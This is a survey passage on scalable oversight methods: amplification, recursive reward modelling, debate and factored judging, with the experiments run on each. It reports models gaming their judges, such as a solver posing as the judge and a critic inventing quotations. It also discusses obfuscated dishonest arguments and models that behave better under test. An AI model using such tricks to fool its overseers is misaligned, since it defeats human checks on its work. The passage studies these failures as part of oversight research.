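The proposal depends on judging work being easier than doing it. Leike and colleagues support this with an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are to compute. Finding a round trip through a network that visits every point exactly once can take exponential time with known methods, but checking a proposed route is quick. If φ(x) means that the user approves of x, ordinary reward modelling is like looking for an answer to

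∃x φ(x), "there is an x that the user approves of".

With one helper the problem becomes

∃x ∀y φ(x, y), "there is an x that the user approves of whatever y the helper brings up".

Each further level adds another alternation between "there is" and "for all". Leike and colleagues note that mathematicians can write basically every statement they care about with finitely many of these, so the method might cover a very wide range of tasks. But the analogy assumes that the user can work out φ once the helpers have finished. For "make it aligned", φ is the missing criterion, so people still wouldn't know what to check for, even if helpers made the check shorter.

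Leike and colleagues leave open whether one helper's mistakes lead to larger mistakes in the next agent. If people can keep the errors within bounds, they say, one could argue by something like mathematical induction that the whole series is aligned, because the first agent is aligned and each aligned agent helps to produce another.

An argument by induction has to concern the same property at every step. An agent that checks spelling has few opportunities to do harm, so it can meet a much lower standard than an agent that runs experiments and still count as aligned. Good behaviour at one level therefore does not establish the property needed at the next. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) distinguishes two ways a step could fail. The feedback may be too poor to produce an accurate reward model, or the tools for looking inside the reward model and the agent may be too weak to prevent deceptive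 behaviour.

### A first test on problems with known answers

Christiano and colleagues tested amplification on five small computing problems. One was to work out where a given item would end up after 64 items were shuffled in the same fixed way a certain number of times. To find its position after 20 shuffles, one can ask where it is after 10, and then where an item starting from there would be after 10 more. Another was to find the shortest path between two points in a network.

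A short program split the questions instead of a person. A second model learned to imitate this program, and the main model learned from the answers the second model put together. The main model never received the correct answers to the full questions during training, but the system did receive correct answers to the simplest questions, such as where an item goes after one shuffle.

The researchers compared this with ordinary training on the correct answers. Amplification solved all five problems with at worst a modest slowdown, although it took about twice as much computation per question. The splitting program handled only 6,000 to 24,000 queries for each problem, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct examples. This difference would have mattered a great deal if a person had done the splitting.

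The shortest-path problem shows how a model could improve without an answer key. To choose the first step towards a destination, the program compared the model's suggestion with a random neighbouring point and kept whichever was closer by the model's own estimate. It also checked whether the suggested point was next to the starting point, and could reject it if it wasn't. Questions about alignment rarely allow such easy and certain checks.

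Every problem had a known answer, so the researchers could measure whether the whole answer was right. But they knew in advance that the splits were sound, and they say the experiments give no evidence about whether people can split interesting real-world tasks. OpenAI wrote in its post about this work that using a real person would introduce complications, and that it planned to use one later.

### Summarising whole books

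A larger test at OpenAI did use people. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained versions of the language model GPT-3 to summarise novels. They split the task by a fixed rule. A program cut each book into passages of about 600 tokens (roughly 450 words), and the model summarised each passage. It then summarised groups of 10 to 13 summaries, and so on until one summary covered the whole book. An average book had about 200 passages, and most books needed three levels of summaries.

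People wrote example summaries and chose the better of two summaries from the model. They could do this quickly because they judged each summary only against the text that the model had received. At the higher levels, that text was a set of earlier summaries, so a person could approve a summary that faithfully repeated a mistake from a lower level. Without splitting, people would have had to read whole books to give feedback, which the researchers estimate would have cost over 50 times as much per judgment.

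To judge the complete summaries, the researchers chose the 40 most popular books of 2020 on Goodreads, which the model could not have seen in training. Two people read each book, wrote their own summaries, and then rated the model's summaries and each other's from 1 to 7. They agreed nearly 80 per cent of the time on which of the model's summaries was better.

The best model got a 6 for just over 5 per cent of its summaries and a 5 for just over 15 per cent. Summaries written by people sometimes got the same scores, but they were significantly better on average. Many of the model's summaries read like lists of events. Its summaries of whole books were rated significantly lower than its work on any of the separate tasks in the tree, which Wu and colleagues attribute to mistakes building up from one level to the next.

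They also describe how a small passage can mislead a summariser. In a scene from *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the heroine's hand. The chapter makes clear that he wants a dance, but the model was given only the passage and reported a marriage proposal. Other details may look unimportant in any one passage, so a chapter summary can reasonably leave out a cold reply or a forgotten letter, even if many such details together show that a marriage is failing.

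In a separate test with known answers, the researchers had another model answer questions about books and films using the summaries. It scored 21.0 for overlap with the known answers when given the longer summaries from one level below the top, and 18.5 when given the final summary. This is unsurprising because longer summaries hold more, but it shows that the last step lost information that mattered for the questions.

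More encouragingly, a model trained only on the first group of passages in each book, and on combining their summaries, did about as well on whole books as a model trained on all levels. So some skill carried over from a small part of the tree to the whole. But Wu and colleagues were disappointed with the training on all levels, and their last model trained this way was worse than the one before. The two methods may have performed similarly partly because the fuller training went badly.

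People would have no equivalent of the whole-book ratings for a successor. Without someone who had read the book, the researchers would have seen only the higher ratings for the parts. They suggest that letting people consult the original text might have reduced the build-up of mistakes. In an alignment tree, the person judging a branch could likewise look at the raw test records as well as other people's conclusions, but this would use up some of the time that splitting saves.

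### When a model chooses the split

In both tests the researchers decided how to split the task. The research group EleutherAI had GPT-3 do more of the splitting itself, on arithmetic with known answers. In one task the model evaluated functions defined in terms of other functions. Following examples in the prompt, it listed the values it needed, worked them out and combined them. With one level of splitting it got 22 per cent of answers right, against 2.8 per cent when it answered directly. With three levels it got 0.9 per cent right, against none when it answered directly.

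The model scored between 21 and 22.5 per cent on a set of word problems, whether or not its prompt included worked steps. Each problem had five possible answers, so guessing would score 20 per cent. The EleutherAI researchers suggest several reasons, including errors in the data and the lack of a single procedure for the problems, which meant the model had to work out which calculations were needed. Current models are far better at arithmetic, so the scores are mainly of historical interest. But the difference between following a known way to split a problem and finding one still matters for alignment, where people have no agreed procedure to show the model.

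Mai, Kaczér and colleagues (2025), in *Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values*, propose training a model to find the split. They think people cannot keep splitting tasks by hand as the tasks become more complex. They also want people to stay involved because human values change, and they object that recursive reward modelling leaves people out after the first round. (Leike and colleagues expect the user's share of the work to shrink, but still give the user a role.)

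In their scheme, a highly capable planner splits a task into sub-tasks. A second AI system, of roughly human ability and already aligned, solves each sub-task and judges the solution. Its developers regularly update it with new human feedback. The planner then puts the solutions together, and a verifier checks whether the result is correct. The planner's reward is

R + r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ,

where R is the verifier's score for the whole and each r is the score for one sub-task.

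This reward creates some problems. If the scores are positive, the planner can get a higher reward by splitting a task into many easy pieces. Averaging the scores would fix that, but the planner would still gain from choosing pieces that are easy to approve. The same system also solves and judges each piece, so it may approve its own mistakes. Finally, R requires a way to check the finished work, which people have for many programs but not for "make Agent N+1 aligned".

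### Whether aligned parts make an aligned whole

Mai and colleagues acknowledge relying on an assumption they call part-to-complete generalisation. The planner gets feedback on whether the parts fit human values, and they expect it to learn to combine the parts in a way that also fits those values. They report no experiments.

They give a counterexample to the idea that this happens automatically. An AI agent has to book a restaurant that suits everyone in a group. It has three good pieces of code: one asks a person for their favourite restaurants, one finds a restaurant that everybody likes, and one books a table. If the agent uses them in that order, it makes one booking. But if it books every restaurant that anyone mentions before looking for one they all like, a group of five people with three favourites each could end up with 15 bookings, even though all three pieces of code would pass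 inspection.

Mai and colleagues suggest limiting how a planner may combine the parts. The bad program in this example has one loop inside another, so a rule against nested loops would have stopped it. But a program with a single loop that booked each person's first choice would obey the rule and still make needless bookings. They also suggest showing the human-level system a summary of the complete solution, although they expect its judgment of the summary to be imperfect.

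Their third suggestion is to avoid making the pieces too simple, because the difficult reasoning then moves into the step that combines them. In any decomposition tree, splitting the leaves further may make them easier for people to check while making the sufficiency claims above them harder to judge. The share of leaves that pass could therefore rise to 99 per cent after a change that made the whole argument harder to check.

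Mai and colleagues also argue that a planner would struggle to cheat when combining the parts, because it would have to pass many separate checks at once. But in the restaurant example, the bad program passes every check on its parts. More checks of the same kind would not help, because they don't test how many tables the program books.

Leveson's point about components also applies to well-meaning people. A thousand clerks could each do one calculation correctly without knowing that together they were designing a weapon. Cotra's version of the assumption takes account of this. She claims only that there may be a way to organise aligned agents that reliably avoids introducing "misaligned optimization" (a search for results that serve the wrong goal), not that every group of aligned agents is itself aligned.

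Such a search can start without anyone intending it. Suppose Hugh asks 1,000 honest copies for a plan to test Agent N+1 and picks the one that looks most thorough. Suppose each plan has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of containing an honest mistake that makes it look better than any sound plan. Hugh will pick a flawed plan with probability 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent, because choosing by appearance favours the rare plan that looks better than it is.

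Researchers could test the assumption on tasks where experts can still judge the finished work. Mai and colleagues suggest sandwiching, in which non-experts supervise a model and experts then check how well the supervisors did. The supervisors would see and rate only the parts, and developers would train the planner on those ratings. Experts would rate the complete results, and developers would use those ratings to train a second planner but not the first. Researchers could then compare the two planners to see how much the first lost by learning from parts alone.

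The assumption would gain support if the experts' ratings rose along with the ratings of the parts, including on larger tasks and after much longer training, and would lose support if the parts kept improving while the complete results did not. Researchers would have to look at the worst results as well as the average, since one serious failure could matter more than many small improvements. Raters in the book experiment scored summaries of whole books lower than summaries of the parts, which is a reason not to take the assumption for granted. However, that experiment was not designed to test the assumption, and it measured the quality of summaries, not whether a system was aligned.

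Even a good result would cover only tasks that experts could judge. People who relied on it for a successor would be assuming that it also holds for tasks that nobody can judge as a whole. They could assume less if they measured the gap between parts and whole on trees with two, three and four levels. If the gap grew with each level, they would have a strong reason not to trust a much deeper tree.

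## Splitting by debate: checking only the disputed step

Amplification needs an answer to every question in the tree, even if a trained model supplies most of them. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a method that leaves almost all of the tree unexamined. Two AI systems argue about an answer in front of a human judge. Each attacks the weakest step in the other's case, and the judge rules only on the last step they still dispute.

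Leaf B2 of the example tree says that the scoring script counted Agent N+1's answers correctly. Suppose the test had 4,096 answers and the script reported 3,900 honest ones. One AI, Alice, defends that total, and another, Bob, attacks it. Alice splits the answers into four blocks of 1,024 and gives a count for each, and the judge checks that the counts add up to 3,900. If the total is wrong, at least one of the four counts is wrong too, so Bob picks a block whose count he disputes. Alice splits that block into four blocks of 256, and so on. After six rounds one answer remains, and the judge reads it and decides whether the script scored it correctly.

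By then the judge has read 24 counts, done six additions and looked at one of the 4,096 leaves. If there were only one scoring mistake, someone checking 100 answers at random would have about a 2.4 per cent chance of finding it. If Alice's total is right, she can defend any block that Bob picks.

### Why a short debate might be enough

In the general version, both AIs see a question, state their answers and take turns making short statements until they reach a limit. The judge then picks a winner, and one side's gain is the other's loss. Irving and colleagues mean this mainly as a training method, and a trained agent can answer without a debate. To check one claim about a successor, people would need to hold a debate about it.

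Their everyday example is where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The debate follows this one line of argument rather than listing each place's beaches, prices and weather. If Alice switches to Hawaii halfway through, she loses because she has given up on Alaska.

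The hope is that one line of argument between strong opponents is evidence about all the lines they could have taken. A beginner at Go can't judge a professional's opening move, but can count the score at the end of a game between two professionals. A game between two beginners would reveal much less about the move. The method therefore depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues say people have to test by experiment.

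### The complexity result

To support the idea, Irving and colleagues prove that a judge who can make only quick checks can get the right answers to very hard questions by watching two perfect players debate them.

To state it exactly, replace the judge with an algorithm H that runs in polynomial time, which means that its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of its input. Working alone, H can decide the questions in a class called P. If an agent may show H a proposed solution x, H can decide the questions in NP. Each further statement adds another alternation between "there is" and "for all", as each extra helper does in recursive reward modelling, so a long debate about a question q decides whether

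∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1.

If the number of statements can grow polynomially with the length of q, these formulas cover PSPACE, the class of yes-or-no questions that a computer can decide with memory polynomial in the length of the question, however long it takes. According to the theorem, optimal play in a debate with polynomially many steps can solve any problem in PSPACE, given a polynomial-time judge chosen for that problem.

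Counting prime numbers shows how large the gain can be. Alice states how many primes there are up to about a billion (2³⁰) and how many of them are in the lower half. Bob says which half she miscounted, she splits that half again, and after 30 rounds they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to do some addition and subtraction and test whether that number is prime.

Optimal play is a strong assumption because it gives the debaters unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and don't expect real systems to reach all of PSPACE.

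The theorem also applies only to questions with a determinate answer, such as "How many primes are there below a billion?" "Is Agent N+1 aligned enough to deploy?" has no determinate answer until somebody settles what would make the answer yes, and that top-level criterion is still missing. If people define the right answer as whatever the judge would accept after a perfect debate, they still have to trust the judge's way of thinking, as with HCH.

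Finally, the judge has to be right about the leaves. A judge who gets 99 per cent of the 4,096 leaves right still makes about 41 mistakes, and a dishonest Bob who knows the judge's habits can steer the debate to one of them. The debate is therefore only as reliable as the judge is on the worst leaf that Bob can reach. The judge must also see genuine evidence at the leaf. As Irving and colleagues point out, nobody can usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if the judge never sees the coin.

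### Arguments with a mistake that nobody can find

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano tried debate with people as both debaters and judges, using physics questions. Dishonest debaters found several tricks, and the researchers changed the rules to stop them. One trick was to shift the meaning of a word, as with "honest" in the example tree. To counter this, the researchers let the opponent question a copy of the debater saved earlier in the debate. The copy has no record of what came next, so it may contradict what the debater said later.

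They found no remedy for what they call obfuscated arguments. These are long arguments with a fatal mistake that neither debater can locate, even if both know the conclusion is wrong.

Suppose Alice claims that Agent N+1 cannot tell tests from real use. She lists 4,096 possible clues, and each leaf of her tree is the claim that one of these clues does not reveal a test. Exactly one leaf is false. Bob is fairly sure that Alice is wrong, because the model behaves slightly better in tests than elsewhere, but he doesn't know which clue it uses. He can only guess at each branch, so he has a 1 in 4,096 chance of reaching the false leaf. Otherwise, the judge checks a true leaf and Alice wins.

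Bob could instead present his own evidence about the model's behaviour, but Alice can reply that his analysis must contain a mistake somewhere, even though she can't find it. The judge then has two long arguments, and each debater says that some step in the other's argument is probably wrong, but nearly every step the judge checks is right.

Barnes and Christiano give a simple example from cryptography. Quick tests show that the very large number RSA-2048 is not prime, but no known practical method can find its factors. A dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false, but would have to factor the number to know which. Barnes and Christiano doubt that this trick would defeat debate, since judges could learn to distrust it. But for every physics question they were studying, it seemed possible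 to build a dishonest argument that they could not tell from an honest one.

Their method for constructing such arguments is to keep choosing sub-claims that are probably true if the answer is right and about 50 per cent likely to be true if it is wrong. This doesn't require knowing which sub-claims are false, so a well-meaning Agent N could produce the same kind of argument by accident. Bowkis and colleagues worry about this sort of honest error.

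If the debaters cannot find the flaw, the judge can do no better than check leaves at random. Barnes and Christiano conclude that people can trust an argument only if it is small enough for a random search to find a single flaw, or robust enough to fail only if it has many flaws. Suppose Alice's conclusion could be wrong only if at least 41 of her 4,096 leaves were false. If it was wrong, 300 random checks would find a false leaf about 96 per cent of the time. Debates between polynomial-time debaters are trustworthy only for questions in MA, the complexity class of questions for which a polynomial-time checker that can make random choices can verify a written proof. MA lies inside PSPACE and is probably much smaller.

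### Asking for probabilities instead of the mistake

One possible solution is to make the debaters write out the whole argument in steps that people can judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that this may be impractical because the written-out argument may be far too long for the AI to produce, even if the AI's own reasoning is short.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) instead changes Bob's job so that he, as the estimator, no longer has to find the false part. Alice, the prover, still splits the claim.

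1. Alice states her answer, and Bob gives the probability that the claim is true.
2. Alice splits the claim into parts, and Bob gives probabilities for them.
3. The rules compare what these probabilities imply about the claim with Bob's earlier number. Alice scores if she correctly said whether that number was too high or too low.
4. Alice picks a part where she thinks Bob is wrong, and they repeat the process on that part.
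5. At the bottom, a person judges one leaf, and the rules compare Bob's probability with the verdict.

Alice's score at the leaf is

a × (v − p),

where p is Bob's probability and v is 1 if the person accepts the leaf and 0 otherwise. The number a is +1 if Alice said that p was too low, −1 if she said it was too high, and 0 if she let it stand. Bob gets the same score with the opposite sign.

Suppose Alice has split a claim into four leaves, one of which is false, and nobody knows which. In ordinary debate, Bob has to guess which leaf is false, and Alice wins three times out of four. Here he can instead give each leaf a 3/4 probability of being true. If Alice picks a leaf and says that 3/4 is too low, she gains 1/4 in three cases out of four and loses 3/4 in the other, so her average gain is zero. If all four leaves were true, she would gain 1/4 every time. Bob can therefore make the bad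 argument score worse than the good one by stating his uncertainty, without ever finding the mistake.

The main theorem depends on a condition called stability. A step is ρ-stable if, whenever the answer to each part has at most a chance ε of being wrong, the chance that the conclusion changes is at most ρε, however the errors are related. In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' example, the claim is that most published studies find that a drug works, and two thirds of them do. With 60 studies, ten of the 40 favourable ones would have to be wrong to make the claim false, so ρ is 4. A claim that needs all of its 60 parts to be true has a ρ of 60, because a mistake about any part overturns it.

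For a tree with d levels, the theorem says that an honest Alice can score at least

1/ρᵈ⁺¹

on average, if she knows the answers to her parts and her split is stable. It also says that for any Alice there is a Bob who can hold her average score to

P(Alice is right)/ρᵈ⁺¹ + η,

where η is a small margin. Bob needs more computation than Alice, but only by a factor that stays manageable if each claim has few parts. The bound on that factor includes 2³ᵠ for q parts, which is 4,096 for four parts and hopeless for 60.

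The condition is awkward for safety cases because the most rigorous kind of tree gives the weakest signal for telling honest arguments from dishonest ones. Bloomfield and Rushby want the parts of every step to guarantee the point above them. A step that needs all of its q parts has a ρ of q, the highest value possible. With four parts at each of six levels, an honest Alice's guaranteed score would be 1/4⁷, or 1/16,384, compared with 1/128 if ρ were 2.

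If Alice knows only unstable ways to split a true claim, she may lose even though both debaters know the claim is true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because rejecting a true claim is safer than accepting a false one, and a dishonest Alice still can't win on average by using an unstable split. But people might have to reject a successor that was fit to deploy.

The guarantee also holds only on average. In the example with four leaves, Alice gains 1/4 in most debates whether or not one leaf is false, and the difference shows only over many debates. This is enough to train an agent on many questions, but people have to decide about one particular successor. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say they do not prove that the judge can always tell who is right. They also leave open how to handle systematic human errors at the leaves and debaters who hide information in their choice of parts.

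Their paper is theoretical and reports no trained debaters. An early version had a mistake in its main theorem, caused by a faulty definition of stability. Three researchers who later joined as authors found and fixed it. Such mistakes would probably last longer in an argument about alignment, where the standards for checking a step are less clear than in mathematics.

### Debates in front of people

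Most experiments have used much simpler debates, in which the judge reads the whole exchange. These experiments show whether an opposing debater helps the judge, but not whether checking one path is enough to judge a tree with thousands of leaves. The tasks described here all had known answers, so the researchers could count how often the judges were right.

Irving and colleagues first tested debate on pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was a simple program that saw only six pixels of each picture, and its accuracy rose from 59.4 to 88.9 per cent when two agents competed to convince it. Early results with people were less encouraging. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) reports in its review of earlier work that Parrish and colleagues found in 2022 that debates of one or two turns did not significantly improve human judges' answers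 to questions about a text. In 2023 Michael and colleagues found that debate helped when skilled people argued, but not when the language model GPT-4 did. Khan and colleagues had positive results in 2024 with AI debaters that could see information the judge could not.

Some of that benefit may have come from debaters quoting useful passages. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, note that the advantage shrinks when the judge can also read the text. This matters when checking a successor, because people may have all the test records and still not understand them.

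*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) reports a more encouraging result for human judges. In the study, 507 people across five conditions chose between a true and a false statement about science or technology. About half of them started with a false belief about the general topic. In the main condition, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each argued for one of the statements in three turns of at most 100 words. Accuracy rose from 41.3 per cent before the debate to 57.6 per cent after it. When a single AI adviser argued for one of the statements, accuracy did not really change (51.3 per cent before and 48.8 per cent after).

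The debates corrected some false beliefs, but the judges were still far from reliable. The percentages are consistent with 53 of 92 people ending up right, when guessing would have given about 46. More confident judges were more likely to be right, but a quarter of those who put their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 were wrong. Weighted votes in small groups were the most accurate, at 65.3 per cent, and discussion after the debate did not improve accuracy.

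Style can also sway people. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people read AI-written debates about detective stories and pick the culprit. The researchers rewrote one side's speeches to use jargon, logical fallacies, extra length or a misleading emphasis on early information. On average, this moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the rewritten side, whether it was accusing the culprit or an innocent suspect. The effect of each trick alone was too uncertain to establish. The researchers kept only rewrites that swayed at least one of six AI judges, so ordinary differences in style may matter less. But training a debater would select for tricks in much the same way, by keeping what worked.

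### Debates in front of AI judges

People can't judge millions of debates, so developers would probably use a weaker AI as the judge during training. Carro and colleagues found mixed results for such judges. Reading debates raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3 to 79.0 per cent, although that change was not statistically significant, and the small model Gemma-3-4B's accuracy fell from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent.

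Elasky and colleagues suggest why debate helps some judges and not others. In their experiment, one AI attempted a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker AI judged whether the solution was correct. In three of five pairings of models, adding the critic reduced the share of wrong solutions that the judge accepted by 7.3 to 10 percentage points. In these pairings, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less with a critic than without one. The researchers acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a rule.

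In this experiment, further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference, because a single critique gave most of the benefit. In a deep tree, the later rounds are supposed to take the judge down to the disputed leaf. The experiment supports having a critic but gives no evidence that a long debate works better than a short one.

Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested debate during training, when models have time to learn how to fool the judge. A Gemini model solved competition-style mathematics problems, and a weaker Gemini model judged its answers. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results. Without a critic, the solver learned to pose as the judge or a critic in its comments, and by 60 per cent of the way through training it was doing so almost every time. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell.

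When a critic was trained as well, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent, compared with 72.6 per cent without a critic and 77.3 per cent for a model trained on the correct answers. The gain is small, but accuracy also stayed near its peak instead of collapsing. This stability may matter more than the two extra points, because on a task without known answers nobody could tell when to stop training.

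In early trials, the critic won almost every debate by writing at great length, until the researchers limited its criticisms to 150 words. When they weakened the judge, the critic often invented quotations from the solver. Kenton and colleagues think that debaters will learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. In a separate trial, the researchers rewarded the critic for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, and it learned only slowly. If bluffing works and telling the truth is hard to learn, then refuting a lie is not always easier than lying. Kenton and colleagues did not test fuzzy tasks, where they expect a judge to have more difficulty telling persuasive arguments from sound ones.

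### What a debate could settle about a successor

"The report includes every test run" is a precise claim about Agent N+1, and debate suits it well. If Agent N left out nineteen bad runs, Bob needs to find only one of them in the company's computing records, and an engineer can then confirm that the report omits it. This works only if the records are complete and Bob can search them.

If Bob finds nothing, people can test how much that means by secretly removing runs from other reports and counting how often he notices. If he notices 95 of 100 such omissions, then finding nothing in this report is good evidence that it has no omissions of the same kind, though not that nobody hid a run more cleverly. People could do this test without knowing whether Agent N+1 is aligned.

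Leaf C2, "results from model organisms apply to Agent N+1", is fuzzy. Suppose researchers gave some models a hidden objective, and a detector found it in nearly all of them. Alice argues that the detector would therefore find a hidden objective in Agent N+1. Bob replies that the researchers put the objective in with a few days of special training, and one that arose during ordinary training might leave different traces. Alice points to similarities between those models and Agent N+1, and Bob questions whether they matter.

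The debate may end on the question of whether the two kinds of objective look alike inside a model. The judge has no known cases of the second kind to compare against, and nobody can deliberately create one the way people can deliberately remove a test run. An expert could give an opinion, but the debate provides no way to check whether it is right.

Another difficulty with the format is that a debater who changes the line of argument loses, even though a sensible view of C2 might rest on a dozen weak considerations. Bowkis and colleagues add that debate has no good way to combine evidence whose errors are related. Barnes and Christiano similarly note that experts are often justified in being 90 per cent confident of something they could not prove to a layperson step by step.

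A debate about C2 could still be useful if people treated the final disagreement as a finding. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight (2026)* goes in this direction by having AI systems work together to reduce a disagreement to simpler points that a weaker judge can verify. For C2, that might lead researchers to look for models that had picked up bad aims without anyone planting them, and test the detector on them. Until they had run that test, the judge would have no sound basis for a verdict on C2.

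## Checking one piece without seeing the rest: experiments with people

In most of the debate experiments, the judge read the whole exchange. Someone checking one leaf of a large tree would see very little of the argument, but the method works only if that person can still reach the right verdict. Ought tested this with people in 2018 and 2019 to gather evidence on whether schemes such as amplification could work. It first split the work, then the checking.

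### Programming in ten-minute turns

From September to November 2018, Ben Goldhaber ran a relay experiment for Ought. Programmers worked on tasks from Project Euler, a website of puzzles that need both mathematical insight and a working program. One of the easier puzzles asks how many ways there are to write one hundred as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers. Each player had ten minutes with a shared document and code editor, then passed both to someone who had seen none of the earlier work. The website could confirm a correct answer automatically.

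Goldhaber's team thought that one player alone would need 20 to 90 minutes per puzzle. Ought counted 281 turns on 40 puzzles, or about 47 hours of work, and the players solved four of them. That is an average of about 70 minutes per puzzle, which might have been enough for one person working alone.

This was not a controlled comparison, because nobody timed the same people working alone. Some of them could not have solved these puzzles under any conditions, and 15 of the 40 puzzles got fewer than five turns. Ought concluded only that a relay of inexperienced players is probably less efficient than one person.

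One player's account explains much of the difference. On some puzzles he opened a ten-page document listing everything earlier players had tried, with no clear next step. A few times he spent his whole turn reading it. He made the most progress when somebody had left a job he could do without understanding the rest. For example, one puzzle about prime numbers needed a fast test for whether a number is prime, which he could write in ten minutes.

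Mistakes were also hard to find. The longest relay had 41 players, who spent almost seven hours on it in total. One line of the program handled a number's first digit wrongly, and the mistake was still there when the last player finished. All 41 could have looked at that line, but finding a bug in a complicated program takes more than ten minutes. Players also had to decide whether to trust code from strangers, some of whom had introduced bugs.

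People in the relay had limited time but could look at everything. In the same period, Ought ran seven one-hour sessions in which people saw only their own piece of a tree. Most of the questions came from the reading test in the SAT, an American university entrance exam, and people usually had 90 seconds per piece. A question that takes one person 5 to 10 minutes took at least one to two hours when a group split it up, and the groups finished only a few questions. Ought concluded that the short time limits made people frantic and that limiting how much text each person could read and write would work better.

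### From doing the work to checking it

In March 2019 Ought switched from having people produce answers in pieces to having them judge answers in pieces. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) gives several reasons. If an expert or a trained model can already produce a good answer, nobody needs to rebuild that ability from small steps. Checking is also often easier than solving, as with a Sudoku. A record of people doing a task gives a model an example to imitate but no measure of how bad its departures from that example are, whereas a judgment that one answer is better than another can be used directly as a training signal.

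The remaining reason was the size of the trees, since Ought had found that any interesting task needed an enormous number of pieces. Ought could save effort by letting fully informed experts answer the easy branches and having an adversary choose which branches to open, but that arrangement was already close to checking an answer in pieces.

In the first version, a judge had to decide what a music critic thought of an album. The judge could read at most 650 characters, far less than the full review. Two experts had read the whole review, and one of them was trying to make the judge accept a wrong answer. Neither could misquote the text. The judge could ask up to six questions, and each question went to a new judge, who was given two conflicting answers and had the same limits.

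These trees became very large too. In one extreme case, 22 people worked through 195 assignments on 42 sub-questions for over two months, and the judge at the top still had no answer. Ought acknowledged that it had not shown the method to be reliable. It had hoped that players would discover good strategies by trying to win, but many of their tricks suited only this game. So its staff took over the design and began again with very small trees. They also planned to give each step to several people, because anyone can misread a question.

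### One step of an argument about a film

Ought published the resulting experiment in January 2020. A staff member read a review by the film critic Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was at least 90 per cent likely to be true or at least 90 per cent likely to be false. The same person then built the best case for the claim from sub-claims and short quotations. A second person who had read the review chose quotations that undermined the case.

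Each judge saw one step, and none saw the review. Some estimated how likely a sub-claim was, given the quotations for and against it. Others estimated how likely the main claim was, assuming all the sub-claims were true. If the judges found even one step weak, the whole claim failed.

Ought collected 2,722 judgments, with at least four people judging each step. It built three versions of each tree to see whether more structure helped.

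| Depth | What one judge saw | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The main claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 0.55 |
| 1 | The main claim and quotations for and against it | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 0.65 |
| 2 | One step, either from quotations to a sub-claim or from sub-claims to the main claim | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 0.69 |

The apparent steady progress in the accuracy figures depends on choices that Ought made after seeing the data. Ought had several probability judgments for each step and needed a rule for turning them into a verdict. The rule ranked the judgments from lowest to highest, and its two settings determined which one to use and how high it had to be. For each depth, Ought picked the settings that accepted the most true claims while keeping more than 80 per cent of the accepted claims true.

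At depth 2, the best rule used the 1st percentile, which is practically the most sceptical judge, and accepted a step if that judge gave it more than 23 per cent. Accuracy fell to 0.59 with the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50 per cent, and to 0.55 with the median judgment and a threshold of 75 per cent. Under both of the latter rules, two in five accepted claims were false.

Rejecting every claim would have scored 0.51. The judges at depth 0 had no evidence, and when they had to choose between true and false, they were right about only 20 of 51 claims. Their score of 0.55 therefore shows how much fitting the rule afterwards can raise a score by itself.

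The step from depth 1 to depth 2 is even weaker evidence. Judges gave correct verdicts on 33 of 51 trees at depth 1 and 34 of 49 at depth 2, and some depth-2 judges had more text to work with. Ought says its results do not show whether the two depths really differ. The results do suggest that giving judges some evidence helped, but they give little reason to think that splitting the argument further also helped.

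The judges disagreed widely about the same steps. They tended to believe what they read, and their average rating for most steps was above 50 per cent, even when the person who wrote the claim knew it was false. This is probably why the most sceptical judge was so useful. Some true claims convinced nearly everyone, but no false claim looked obviously false to everyone. Ought thought its instructions might have been unclear, and suggested trying something simpler first, such as arguments about arithmetic.

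### What the judges missed

Ought studied the errors made by the rule with the 25th percentile and the 50 per cent bar. It lists nine false claims that passed and twelve true claims that failed, although its accuracy figure implies that eight false claims passed.

One of the false claims was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. In the supporting quotations, the reviewer called the activists "rich kids angry at their parents" and said the film was about "slumming brats". A judge who read only these words could reasonably picture teenagers. But the reviewer was insulting adults in their twenties, and elsewhere mentioned that one of them had finished college.

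If S is the claim, q the quotation and t the whole review, Ought describes such cases as

P(S | q) > 0.6 but P(S | q, t) < 0.1.

The person arguing against the claim could quote only 200 characters, and the clues about the activists' ages were scattered across a review that could be as long as 5,000. Neither more careful judges nor additional ones would have solved this problem, because the judges gave a sensible answer to the question they were asked, and any added judges would have lacked the same information.

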